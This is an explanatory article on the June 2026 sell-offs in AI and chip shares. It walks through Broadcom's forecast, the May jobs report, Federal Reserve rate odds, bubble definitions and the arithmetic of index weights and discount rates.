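# The AI stock sell-offs of June 2026 and the bubble debate

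## AI shares before June 2026 and what is meant by a bubble

The shares of companies that build or supply artificial intelligence fell sharply twice in June 2026. On Friday, June 5, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, lost 4.2%. On Tuesday, June 23, chip shares fell around the world and the KOSPI, South Korea's main index, lost almost 10%. Both were sell-offs, which are fast, broad falls in prices as many holders sell at once. They interrupted the steepest quarterly climb in chip shares since at least 1994 and revived a debate, then more than a year old, over whether AI shares are in a bubble.

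### Who pays whom

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and access to their models. The models run on computers in data centres, and the developers rent much of this computing capacity from cloud companies. The largest builders of data centres, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers, and they also run their own AI products. Hyperscalers fill their data centres with processors from designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The processors need memory chips, and the factories that make both kinds of chip need machines from companies such as Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research.

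At every link, one company's spending is another's revenue. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) noted in *Dizzying deal delirium*, a commentary for Fortune, that Microsoft alone accounted for almost 20% of Nvidia's annualised revenue in early 2025. They also described OpenAI's promise to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, but OpenAI expected to take in $13 billion in 2025, so much of Oracle's future revenue depended on money OpenAI had yet to earn or raise. Some money also flows from supplier to customer. Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a large user of its chips, which helps OpenAI pay for them.

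Accounting makes the early years look better at the suppliers' end. A chip maker books a sale as revenue at once. The buyer treats the same purchase as capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets, and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the equipment. So chip makers can report enormous profits well before anyone knows whether the data centres will pay. If a hyperscaler then cuts its orders, the supplier's revenue drops right away. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, named this as investors' biggest worry in Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks’ Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report: would the hyperscalers keep raising their spending after 2026? (Muse thought they would.)

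The largest profits go to whoever makes the scarcest part, which in the first half of 2026 was memory. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and Micron are the leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast chips that feed data to an AI processor. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output of these chips by May, according to Euronews (2026). New factories are expensive and take years to build, so extra demand mostly pushed up prices. Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026) reports that Micron earned $1.91 a share in the quarter that ended in May 2025 and $25.11 a year later. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 39% to 84.9%, based on figures in the Miami Herald. These profits are real, but they depend on a shortage, and past shortages of memory chips have ended.

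### Market value, earnings multiples and index weights

A company's market value, or market capitalisation, is its share price times its number of shares. Samsung's passed $1 trillion on May 6, 2026, Micron's on May 26 and SK Hynix's on May 27, according to The Star's *SK Hynix joins US$1 trillion club after Samsung, Micron* (2026). The last trade sets the price for every share, including the great majority that did not change hands that day, so market value can rise or fall by hundreds of billions of dollars in an afternoon without investors putting in or taking out that much money.

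To judge whether a share price is high, investors usually start with the price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), which is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. A $100 share in a company that earns $4 a share has a P/E of 25. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, had roughly the same P/E in June 2026. A trailing P/E uses profit already earned, while a forward P/E uses analysts' forecasts. The two can differ widely for a fast-growing company.

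Two chip makers show how differently the ratio can behave in a boom. Marvell's shares more than tripled in under six months and its P/E rose from about 30 to nearly 100, according to ABC News' *AI stock slump raises question if investors are taking profits* (2026), an Associated Press report. Buyers were paying for profits that had not yet arrived. Micron's shares quadrupled in the same half-year but traded at only about eight times forecast earnings, because the forecasts had risen so much. In a boom-and-bust industry, a stock can look cheap relative to forecast earnings because investors don't expect the profits to last. Advisor Perspectives noted that some on Wall Street read Micron's low ratio this way.

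The daily headlines mostly concern indices. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite weight their members by market value, so a company's weight is its own market value divided by the total for the index (the S&P 500 leaves out shares that don't trade freely). What a share adds to the index's return is then

contribution = weight × return.

If a company makes up 5% of an index and its shares fall 10% in a day, it takes half a percentage point off the index (0.05 × −10% = −0.5%). A company with a weight of 0.1% would take off only a tenth of a point even if its shares lost all their value overnight. Shares that outperform the rest become a bigger part of the index, so their later moves affect it more.

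In May 2026, technology shares in the S&P 500 rose more than 15% while most of the index's other sectors lost ground, and the index still gained 5.1%, according to the Associated Press in Newsday (2026). A sector that made up a third of the index's value would add five percentage points by rising 15%, which is nearly the whole gain. The Dow Jones Industrial Average weights its 30 members by share price rather than market value, and it can move differently from the S&P 500. On June 4, the day before the first sell-off, the Dow jumped 1.7% to a record as banks rose, while the Nasdaq slipped 0.1% because several big AI shares were already falling, as reported in Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/4/2026* (2026).

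### The climb from March to June

The rally started from a low caused mainly by the war with Iran rather than by AI. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, tankers stopped moving through the Strait of Hormuz, and oil prices rose sharply. The S&P 500 lost 5.1% in March, according to S&P Global's *Major US stock indexes fall over 5% in March* (2026). On March 30 it closed 9.1% below the record it set in January, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026).

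Hopes of peace drove the first part of the rise. By April 15 the S&P 500 had passed its January record, according to closing prices in the San Mateo Daily Journal, although the war was unsettled and a ceasefire was barely holding. AI shares and strong profits then drove the index higher. Companies in the S&P 500 reported profit growth of 28% for the latest quarter, and the index rose for nine weeks in a row to May 29, its longest winning streak since December 2023. Wealth Professional's *Wall Street notches its longest winning streak since 2023*, citing Reuters, reported 11 record closes in May. The last record before the sell-off came on June 2, and Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 6/2/2026* (2026) lists that day's levels.

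| Close on | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 | 6,343.72 | 20,794.64 | Associated Press |
| April 15 | 7,022.95 | 24,016.02 | San Mateo Daily Journal |
| May 29 | 7,580.06 | 26,972.62 | Newsday |
| June 2 | 7,609.78 | 27,093.90 | Associated Press |

The S&P 500 gained 20.0% from the low to June 2, and the Nasdaq gained 30.3%. About half of the S&P 500's gain only recovered the earlier loss. The index was up about 9% from its January record, a good but not extraordinary gain for five months.

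The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which covers 30 large chip makers listed in the US, rose 69% in April and May, according to the Herald Business. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that SK Hynix shares had gained more than 1,000% in the 12 months to May 27. South Korea's KOSPI index, in which SK Hynix and Samsung have very large weights, had doubled since New Year.

The spring gains in AI shares were uneven even among chip makers, and were mostly in memory companies, Intel, AMD and a few smaller names. Over the whole second quarter, including both June sell-offs, Intel rose 216% and AMD about 186%, while Micron more than tripled. Broadcom rose 22% and Nvidia 14.7%. Nvidia, the largest company in the world and the one most people associate with AI chips, was the weakest member of the semiconductor index for the year to late June, up 4.5%. Sean Sun, a portfolio manager at Thornburg,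 told Bloomberg that investors were following the bottlenecks, which had moved from Nvidia's processors to memory.

### What counts as a bubble

Investors had been through AI scares before June 2026. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far less computing than its American rivals. In late 2025 the worry was overspending. *Is It a Bubble?* (Marks, 2025), a December memo to clients of the investment firm Oaktree, described news reports full of fear that America's biggest companies were propping up a bubble. In February 2026 investors had nearly the opposite fear, and dumped software and cybersecurity shares because AI products might take those companies' customers, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026).

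People on all sides of the debate used the word "bubble", often to mean different things. In the sense that matters most to investors, a bubble exists when buyers pay far more for shares than future profits can justify because they expect to resell at a higher price. This is close to the definition in *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008), an entry in a standard dictionary of economics. Someone who overpays out of optimism about a company's profits and means to keep the shares for good is not part of a bubble in this sense, because they don't plan to resell.

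The theory makes this exact. A share's fundamental value is the sum of all the cash it will pay its owners, with later payments marked down for the wait. If the payments are d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and r is the yearly return that investors require, then

fundamental value = d₁/(1+r) + d₂/(1+r)² + d₃/(1+r)³ + …

and the bubble is whatever part of the price is left over. That part pays no dividends, so the only reason to hold it is that it will grow, and it must grow at the rate r on average or rational owners will sell. If it might burst, it has to grow faster while it lasts. With a required return of 8% and a one-in-ten chance each year that the excess vanishes, the surviving excess must grow by 1.08/0.9 − 1, or 20% a year. In this model, buyers who know perfectly well that they are in a bubble can still hold on, provided the price is climbing fast enough to pay them for the risk.

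*What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of the literature, lists several other definitions. The economist Robert Shiller emphasizes psychology. In his account, news of rising prices spreads enthusiasm from person to person, along with stories that seem to justify the rise. The historian Charles Kindleberger used the term for any rapid, unsustainable price rise that later collapses. Eugene Fama, who doubts that share-price bubbles exist, defines a bubble as "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline."

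Kindleberger's definition matches everyday speech, but it has a flaw that bears directly on June 2026. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that one piece of news can raise demand for an asset and a later, unrelated piece of news can lower it, and both prices may have been reasonable at the time. It is therefore circular to call the first price unsustainable because it was not sustained. For example, if investors expect a company to earn $10 a share every year and then learn that it will earn $8, the price should fall by a fifth even if there was no bubble.

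Booms do not reliably end in crashes either. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You searched US data from 1928 on for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude mere recoveries. In 21 of the 40 cases they found, prices fell by 40% or more within two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising, by 46% on average over the two years. Crashes were more likely after larger gains. The chance of a crash was 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% after 100 and 80% after 150. The sample is small, and four of the 40 industries were parts of the same technology boom in the late 1990s.

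A huge run-up is a fair reason to worry about chip shares, and one bad Friday adds little to that worry. A further rise would not prove that all is well, either. In the same data, prices in the 21 cases that crashed peaked six months, on average, after the run-up first met the test, and gained another 30% in between.

Knowing the fundamental value of AI shares would settle whether they are in a bubble, but nobody can observe it because it consists of profits that lie years ahead. People argue about AI instead, and tend to confuse three questions: whether it is useful, whether the companies building it will make money, and whether their shares are priced correctly.

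There is little dispute left about whether AI is useful. Marks (2026) reported in *AI Hurtles Ahead* that demand for running AI models was growing quickly and, according to people in the industry, already exceeded supply. Three days after the June 5 sell-off, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*, a Fortune article about the critics, that even the sceptics concede AI is real. He added that the sell-off did not prove any of them right.

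A technology can be important without earning large profits for the companies that build it, because competition tends to pass the benefits to customers. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that US producers kept only about 2.2% of the gains from technological advance between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?* That is an average across the whole economy, and a company with a scarce product can do far better for a time, as Micron has. A small share of an enormous gain may also be a lot of money.

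A company can earn large profits and still disappoint shareholders who paid too much for its shares. In a passage quoted by Morningstar, Marks distinguishes bubbles built on financial fashion from those built on real inventions. He says the second kind speeds up progress but also destroys investors' wealth. Marvell, for example, has a P/E of nearly 100. If its profit quadrupled but the market then valued it at about 25 times earnings, like the average company in the S&P 500, its share price would be roughly unchanged.

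## June 5: the Nasdaq falls 4.2% and chip stocks lose over $1 trillion

Buyers were eager in the first days of June. Marvell's shares rose 32.5% on June 2, their best day since they began trading, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street sets more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026). Broadcom, a chip designer worth about eight times as much as Marvell, was to publish its quarterly results the next evening. Its shares had gained 15% in two weeks, helped by Marvell's strong results, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026), a Reuters report.

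### A record quarter that disappointed

Broadcom helps companies such as Alphabet and Meta design their own AI processors as an alternative to Nvidia's expensive chips. After trading ended on June 3, Broadcom (2026) reported record revenue of $22.2 billion for the quarter to May 3, up 48% from a year earlier. AI chips brought in $10.8 billion of that, up 143% and more than the company had forecast. For the next quarter, it forecast AI chip revenue of $16.0 billion, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

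Analysts had predicted $17.2 billion on average, according to Ranasinghe (2026), in *Broadcom Stock Fall To 16 Month Low On AI Chip Sales Forecast*, so Broadcom's forecast was 7% short. Asia Business Daily's *[New York Stocks] Shift from AI Semiconductors to Defensive Stocks... Mixed Close* (2026) gives a lower estimate of $16.36 billion, which would make the gap only about 2%. Such averages depend on which analysts are counted. Total revenue for the past quarter missed expectations by less than half a percent, although it was the first miss since December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (2026). Broadcom's forecast for total revenue in the next quarter was higher than analysts expected.

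Broadcom's target for fiscal 2027 probably mattered more than these misses, which look too small to explain what followed. In March the company had forecast more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue for that year, and on June 3 its chief executive, Hock Tan, repeated the figure without raising it. Tan had raised the company's AI forecast in previous quarters, and many investors hoped he would do so again. SiliconANGLE reported that the shares fell a little when the results came out and much further after Tan left the target unchanged.

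An unchanged target also implied slower growth. Broadcom sold $20.2 billion of AI chips in fiscal 2025 and expected to sell $56 billion in fiscal 2026, an increase of 177%. Growing from $56 billion to $100 billion would be an increase of 79%. Tan said "in excess of" $100 billion, so sales could be well above that, but he did not give the higher figure that some investors wanted.

Suppose buyers had expected revenue of $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and returned to $100 billion after hearing Tan. If they expected the same profit on each dollar of revenue and paid the same multiple of earnings, the price would fall 13%, even after a good quarter. The $115 billion is hypothetical, but the actual price moved in a similar way. Broadcom had risen 15% over two weeks in anticipation of the results, from about $417 to $479.23 at the close on June 3. On June 4 it closed at $418.91, losing nearly all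 of that gain.

Little in the results pointed to weak demand. Broadcom took more than $30 billion of AI orders in the quarter and shipped about $11 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Tan said the new orders were not for immediate delivery because customers had to get other things ready first. He also said Broadcom would sell some customers only the chips, instead of complete systems with servers and networking equipment. That could hold down revenue even as chip sales rise, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Broadcom CEO unnerves AI backers* suggests it as a possible reason for the fall. At least 22 analysts still raised their price targets. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein expected the shares to pause for a couple of quarters and become interesting again in 2027.

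Published figures for Broadcom's fall on June 4 range from 12.6% to nearly 16%, mostly because reporters looked at different times of day. SiliconANGLE's "almost 14%" is from evening trading on June 3. *Broadcom Sinks 14% on Soft AI Chip Outlook Despite Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) used a price of around $410 from the morning of June 4, and BNN Bloomberg's "more than 14 per cent" is also a morning figure. Asia Business Daily's figure of nearly 16% was the low point of the session. The stock closed down 12.59%, which is the figure to compare with other days. BNN Bloomberg warned that Broadcom would lose more than $315 billion of market value if the morning's price held. The closing price implies a loss of about $286 billion.

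On June 4, the selling was mostly limited to AI stocks. The semiconductor index lost about 2%, while UnitedHealth rose 5.2% and JPMorgan Chase 3.3%. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told Asia Business Daily that the problem was more the conditions under which investors had set Broadcom's share price than the company's earnings.

### Closing prices on June 5

The next day chip shares fell five times as far. *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, gives the closing levels below, and Pedone and Nguyen's *Marvell, Micron shares tumble as the chip sector suffers its worst day* gives the semiconductor index's fall.

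| Index | Change on June 5 | Close | Largest one-day fall since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −4.18% | 25,709.43 | April 2025 |
| S&P 500 | −2.64% | 7,383.74 | October 10, 2025 |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1.35% | 50,866.78 | – |
| Semiconductor index | −10.3% | – | March 16, 2020 |

Headlines about the "worst day since" some date referred to different indices, which are easy to confuse. The Nasdaq had its worst day since April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs shook the whole market. The S&P 500 had its worst day since October 10, 2025, when the Trump administration threatened a 100% tariff on goods from China (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Markets have worst day since October as tech stocks lead the way*). Because the Nasdaq's comparison goes back further, technology shares must have accounted for a larger part of the loss in June than in October.

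Among the large chip makers, Marvell lost 16.7%, Micron 13.3%, Intel 11.3%, AMD 10.9%, Broadcom 7.9% and Nvidia 6.2%. Broadcom lost almost 20% over two days. US-listed chip makers lost a combined $1.3 trillion or so in market value, according to Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026). Nvidia had the smallest percentage fall of the six but accounted for more than $300 billion of the total loss because it was so much larger. Its market value fell below $5 trillion.

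Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 5.8% as a group. If they made up about a third of the index, their fall lowered it by 1.9 percentage points (0.33 × 5.8%), nearly three quarters of its total loss. The other companies' shares split almost evenly between gains and losses, and the S&P 500's nine-week run of gains ended mainly because its largest members fell.

After the sell-off, the semiconductor index was still 73% higher than at the start of the year. It had fallen 12% in the two sessions after its record on June 3, so it must have been up about 97% at its peak.

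### How much interest rates explain

The usual explanation was fear of higher interest rates. At 8:30 a.m. in New York, the US government reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, about twice what economists expected, and investors concluded that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was more likely to raise rates than to cut them. Axios reported in *Chips sector bloodbath drags Nasdaq down 4.2%* (2026) that the jobs report triggered a jump in bond yields, which would make it more expensive for AI companies to sustain their spending. Higher rates also raise the return that investors require, which lowers the present value of profits expected years from now.

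Chip shares were falling before the report came out at 8:30 a.m. in New York. In Asia, where trading ends hours earlier, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron fell 7%, according to The Journal's *Asian shares drop, with South Korea's Kospi down more than 5%*. European technology shares were down 2% at 3:13 a.m. New York time, according to Dawn's *European shares slip as Mideast tensions linger; tech stocks pause rally* (2026). They had gained more than 33% in two months.

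By 6:41 a.m., Nvidia had fallen 1.2% in US premarket trading, and Intel, Micron, AMD and Broadcom had fallen by as much as 2.5%, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq, S&P futures decline as semiconductors slip; payrolls in focus* (2026). Nasdaq-100 futures were down 0.88%, while Dow futures were up slightly. Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a later date, and their prices show where traders expect an index to open. So investors were selling technology stocks and holding on to others nearly two hours before the payrolls report.

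The early losses were small, however. Although the Nasdaq-100 is a narrower index than the Nasdaq Composite, comparing the two suggests that only about a fifth of the day's fall had happened by then. Interest rates cannot have started the decline, but they may have made it much worse. At 9:09 a.m., more than half an hour after the jobs figures came out, Nasdaq-100 futures pointed sharply lower and S&P 500 futures only modestly lower, according to *Stock Futures Stalled by Hotter-Than-Expected Jobs Report* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2026). The S&P 500 then lost 2.6% by the close. Traders usually react to a jobs report within minutes, so a fall that keeps deepening all day suggests that the report was not the only cause. Perhaps people were also selling because prices were falling.

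The mix of winners and losers is another reason to doubt that fear of higher interest rates explains the sell-off. Consumer staples (such as food and household goods), utilities, healthcare and financial shares all rose on June 5. The rise in financial shares fits the rate explanation, since banks can profit from higher rates. But a scare about rates should have hurt utilities, because they borrow heavily and many people hold them for their dividends, which look less attractive when bonds pay more. David Nicholas of Nicholas Wealth Management told Pedone and Nguyen that the strength outside technology pointed to a correction in semiconductors rather than a broad retreat from risky assets.

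That reading fits large companies better than small ones. On the Nasdaq exchange, 3,737 stocks fell and 1,074 rose, and on the New York Stock Exchange about three fell for each one that rose. Most of those companies have nothing to do with AI chips. Smaller companies tend to depend more on borrowing, so one would expect their shares to fall if the jobs report itself caused some of the losses.

### Overbought shares or doubted demand

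Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, told Reuters that semiconductors were "way overbought" and that positioning, meaning what investors already held, drove the move more than fundamentals did. A stock is overbought when its price has risen so fast that most people who want it already own it, which leaves few buyers if some holders sell. On this account, modest bad news can cause a large fall without changing anyone's view of the companies. Kwon did not think the long rise in chip shares was over.

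Several others said much the same. Before the New York market opened, Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, had warned of crowded positions. Rasgon told Pedone and Nguyen that investors had crowded into chips because no other investments were doing well, and that they might be selling some winners to buy shares in the rocket company SpaceX, which was about to go public. The following Monday, Marc Velan of Lucerne Asset Management in Singapore told Reuters that the sell-off was "a positioning and momentum unwind", as reported in the Miami Herald's *Tumbling tech darlings slam brakes on AI rally* (2026). If Velan and Kwon are right, much of the selling was profit-taking.

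The size of the individual losses supports them. Marvell, Micron, Intel and AMD, the big winners of the spring, lost between 11% and 17%. Nvidia, which had gained far less, lost 6.2%, although it depends on AI data-centre spending at least as much as Intel does. A general loss of faith in AI spending should have hit Nvidia harder. But volatile shares tend to fall further on any bad news, so the pattern cannot prove that crowding was the cause. The word "overbought" is also a little too convenient, because it can be applied to any fall that follows a steep rise, and neither Kwon nor Velan offered figures on who was selling.

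Dennis Dick, a trader at Triple D Trading, told Reuters that many people had been "blindly buying the dip", that is, buying whenever prices fell because this had kept making money. Buying shares in order to resell them at a higher price is the behaviour that defines a bubble. Dick was giving his impression of other traders, though, and could not say how much of the market they made up.

Other commentators thought investors had begun to doubt the AI boom itself. Ma (2026), in *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath*, attributed the sell-off to fears about how long the boom would last, set off by Broadcom's forecast and made worse by worries about interest rates. Bob Savage, head of markets macro strategy at the bank BNY, said the idea of AI driving everything had "frayed" that week. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management blamed both Broadcom and interest rates, and said the unchanged target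 confused investors because AI sales were growing so fast. Meta fell 5.5% after the Financial Times reported that it might sell new shares to help pay for data centres. Investors could take that as a sign that even one of the largest technology companies was short of cash for its plans.

Matt Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush, was concerned specifically about memory. The shortage that kept prices high could end if customers cut back or manufacturers made more. Bloomberg had reported that SK Hynix was preparing to double its capacity for the main type of memory chip by 2031, and according to another report, Samsung also planned to expand. These reports might help explain Micron's 13.3% loss. But Bryson told Pedone and Nguyen that the new supply would probably not affect the market before 2029.

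On June 5 there was little evidence that demand had changed. Broadcom had taken nearly three times as many AI orders as it shipped, and no large customer had announced a cut. Investors learned that growth might be less spectacular than they had hoped, and many of them owned shares whose prices left no room for disappointment. Crowding into the same stocks seems the best explanation for the size of the chip makers' losses. Broadcom gave investors a first reason to sell, and the jobs report gave them another. This is a judgement about likely motives, since several causes acted within two days and prices don't show why people sold.

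### Europe and Asia

European stock indexes changed little on June 5. The Stoxx 600, an index of 600 European companies, fell 0.29%, and London's FTSE 100 rose 0.08%, according to Sharecast News' *Europe close* (2026). Europe has fewer large technology companies than the US or East Asia, but its technology shares fell sharply. *European Stocks Swing Lower* (Joaquim, 2026) reported that the German chip maker Infineon and the network-equipment maker Nokia both fell over 7%.

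Asian markets had closed before the worst of the selling in New York, so investors in Asia responded on Monday, June 8. Japan's Nikkei fell 3.85%, with Tokyo Electron down 7.45%, chip-testing company Advantest down 5.72% and SoftBank, a large investor in AI, down 6.1% (Sharecast News, *Asia report*, 2026). Taiwan's main index was down 3.9% during the morning. Hong Kong's Hang Seng and the Shanghai Composite fell less, by 1.22% and 1.7%. South Korea's KOSPI, in which two memory makers account for more than 40% of the value, fell the most.

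Monday's falls are only weak evidence that chips were the problem, even though their order roughly fits that explanation. Over the weekend Iran struck Israel and Israel retaliated, and oil rose about 3.5%. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea import nearly all their oil, so there was a second reason for their markets to fall further than most. Patrick Munnelly, a strategist at the broker TickMill, told Sharecast that higher oil prices and strong US hiring were together pushing up US interest rates, and that this combination was harder for the Federal Reserve to ignore than higher oil prices alone.

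### The reversal of June 9

US chip shares recovered much of their loss on June 8. Micron gained 9.9%, which still left it almost 5% below its price before the sell-off, and Marvell rose 10% on news that it would join the S&P 500. Asian shares followed on June 9. Tokyo Electron rose 10% after reports of strong demand for SpaceX shares and a deal between Nvidia and SK Hynix, according to MNI's *ASIA STOCKS*.

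US technology shares fell again on June 9, this time without any obvious news. The Nasdaq was down more than 4% around midday but recovered to close about 1% lower. *Wall Street dumped nearly $1 trillion in tech stocks by midday* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that nobody knew exactly why stocks had fallen. Micron went from a gain of 4.2% to a loss of 7.6% (Choe, 2026, *Mystery NASDAQ selloff adds tension into a make-or-break week*). The S&P 500 ranged from a gain of 1% to a loss of 2.3% and closed at 7,386.65 (WTOP, 2026, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 6/9/2026*), three points above its June 5 close.

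Commentators suggested several reasons. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, attributed the early fall to continued profit-taking in highly valued AI shares. Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management thought that SpaceX was drawing money out of technology shares, and called a recent sale of new shares by Alphabet the first warning. Roytburg pointed to inflation figures due on Wednesday and Thursday, since funds often reduce their riskiest holdings before news that could affect interest rates. Other investors seemed to be moving into neglected consumer companies. The most striking example was the food company J.M. Smucker, which rose 11.2%, though it had also just reported a better profit than analysts expected.

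Michael Monaghan of Founder ETFs said that prices dropped without a rush to sell because buyers had stepped back. This would explain how the Nasdaq could lose 4% and regain most of it within hours. But trading was heavier than usual that day. Investors traded 24.77 billion shares, according to MetaTrader's *Stock Market News for Jun 10, 2026* (2026), compared with a recent average of 20 billion and with 22.89 billion on June 5. The total includes the recovery as well as the fall, so buyers may still have been scarce around noon.

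Chip shares dropped sharply again on June 9, even though the yield on the ten-year US government bond, which had risen on June 5, eased from 4.56% to 4.54% and oil became cheaper. They can evidently fall sharply without a scare about interest rates. In the wider market, slightly more shares on the Nasdaq exchange rose than fell on June 9, while on June 5 more than three had fallen for each one that rose. Part of the difference is that prices had recovered by the close on June 9. Even so, the jobs report probably did more to spread the June 5 losses to companies outside AI than to deepen those of the chip makers.

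## Interest rates and the Federal Reserve

A good jobs report helped push share prices down on June 5 because strong hiring gives the Federal Reserve (the Fed) less reason to cut interest rates. US law gives the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. Its main tool is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans and which most other interest rates follow to some degree. When people are losing their jobs, the Fed has a reason to cut this rate even if inflation is too high, but when employers are hiring freely, it can concentrate on inflation.

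### Jobs, oil and inflation

The US economy added 172,000 jobs in May, compared with the 85,000 predicted by economists polled by the data company LSEG, according to Fox Business' *US economy added 172,000 jobs in May, beating expectations* (2026). The government also raised its figure for March from 185,000 to 214,000 and its figure for April from 115,000 to 179,000. These revisions added 93,000 jobs, slightly more than the 87,000 by which May exceeded the forecast. Unemployment stayed at 4.3%.

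Inflation had been above the Fed's 2% target for five years, and tariffs were already pushing prices up before the oil shock from the war with Iran. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose by a third, from about $70 a barrel before the war to $93.09 on June 5, according to Troise and Veiga (2026) in *Markets have worst day since October*. The increase raised the price of fuel and of anything that has to be shipped. The Fed's preferred measure of consumer prices was 3.8% higher in April than a year earlier. Fed staff estimated that the figure reached 4.1% in May, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) from its June meeting.

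Oil explained only part of the inflation. Excluding energy and most food, prices were still up 3.3% in April. Fed staff blamed tariffs, the war and surging demand from the construction of AI data centres. Many of the officials who set rates expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity. Some thought AI would lower prices by making workers more productive, but they expected this to take time. The spending that had lifted chip shares was therefore also giving the Fed a reason to raise rates.

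Investors reacted to the jobs report by selling US government bonds, called Treasuries. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it is repaid, so yields rise when bond prices fall. Ma reported that the ten-year yield rose 5.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 4.53% on June 5. Some of that rise probably came before the jobs report, because Troise and Veiga give 4.50% just before its release and 4.54% afterwards. The two-year yield, which follows expected Fed decisions more closely, rose from 4.04% to 4.16%. Oil prices fell 2% that day, which would normally lower yields, so the jobs report is the most likely cause of the rise.

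### What the odds of a rate rise referred to

News reports in June quoted different odds of a rate rise. Most came from FedWatch, a CME Group tool that turns the prices of federal funds futures into probabilities. For example, if the only possible outcomes of a meeting are no change and a rise of 25 basis points, and futures prices imply an average rate 12.5 basis points above the present one, the odds of a rise are 50%.

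On June 5 the FedWatch odds of an interest rate rise at the Fed's December meeting were 42.7%, according to Michael West Media's *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips stocks slide* (2026). Troise and Veiga, also using FedWatch that day, reported odds of more than 60% that the Fed would raise rates by the end of the year. The December meeting is the last of the year, so the figures appear to conflict. They probably differ because FedWatch lists separate odds for each level the rate might reach. The 42.7% may be the chance that the rate would be exactly a quarter of a point higher after the December meeting, while the larger figure also includes bigger increases.

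On June 23, the day of the second sell-off, the odds of a rate rise by the September meeting were about 50%, according to ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026). The earlier figure of 42.7% was for a deadline twelve weeks later, so investors had become considerably more worried about a rise.

Odds of this kind can also exaggerate what investors expect. Futures prices include a term premium, extra compensation for the risk that rates will move. Before the June meeting, market prices implied one rise by the middle of 2027, but the Fed's market staff thought term premiums had probably inflated that estimate. In a Fed survey for the same meeting, the typical respondent thought the most likely outcome was no change until early 2027, followed by a cut.

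### How a higher rate lowers the value of distant profits

Investors can always buy Treasuries instead of shares. When yields rise, they therefore tend to require a higher return on shares, which is r in the formula for fundamental value. Suppose the payout in that formula grows at a constant rate g forever. After the markdown, each year's payout is then worth (1+g)/(1+r) times the one before it, and as long as g is smaller than r, the endless sum comes to

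price = next year's payout / (r − g).

If investors require a return (r) of 8% and payouts grow at a rate (g) of 5%, a share is worth 1/0.03, or 33.3 times next year's payout. If r rises to 8.5%, the share is worth 28.6 times the payout, a fall of 14%. The fall is this large because the extra half percentage point widens the gap between r and g by a sixth.

The ten-year yield rose 5.5 basis points on June 5. If the discount rate r rises by the same amount, from 8% to 8.055%, the price in this example falls from 33.3 to 32.7 times the payout, or about 1.8%. The semiconductor index fell 10.3% that day. For the price in the example to fall that much, r would have to rise by about 34 basis points, about six times the rise in the ten-year yield.

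Chip makers grow faster than the average company, which narrows the gap between the discount rate (r) and the growth rate (g) and makes their share prices more sensitive to interest rates. But for a rise of 5.5 basis points to take 10% off the price, the gap would have to be only about half a percentage point, and the share would then sell for about 200 times next year's payout. Micron sold for about eight times forecast earnings, so investors were paying mostly for its profits in the next few years, yet its shares fell more than any others in the S&P 500 on June 5. Even a single payment due in 20 years loses only about 1% of its present value when r rises from 8% to 8.055%.

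Fear of further rate rises could account for only a little of the rest of the fall, if it works through discounting alone. The ten-year yield already reflects what investors expect short-term rates to average over the next ten years, so adding the expected rises on top would count them twice. The two-year yield rose more, by 12 basis points, but if investors require an extra 12 basis points of return a year for two years and nothing else changes, the price of a stock falls by only about 0.2%.

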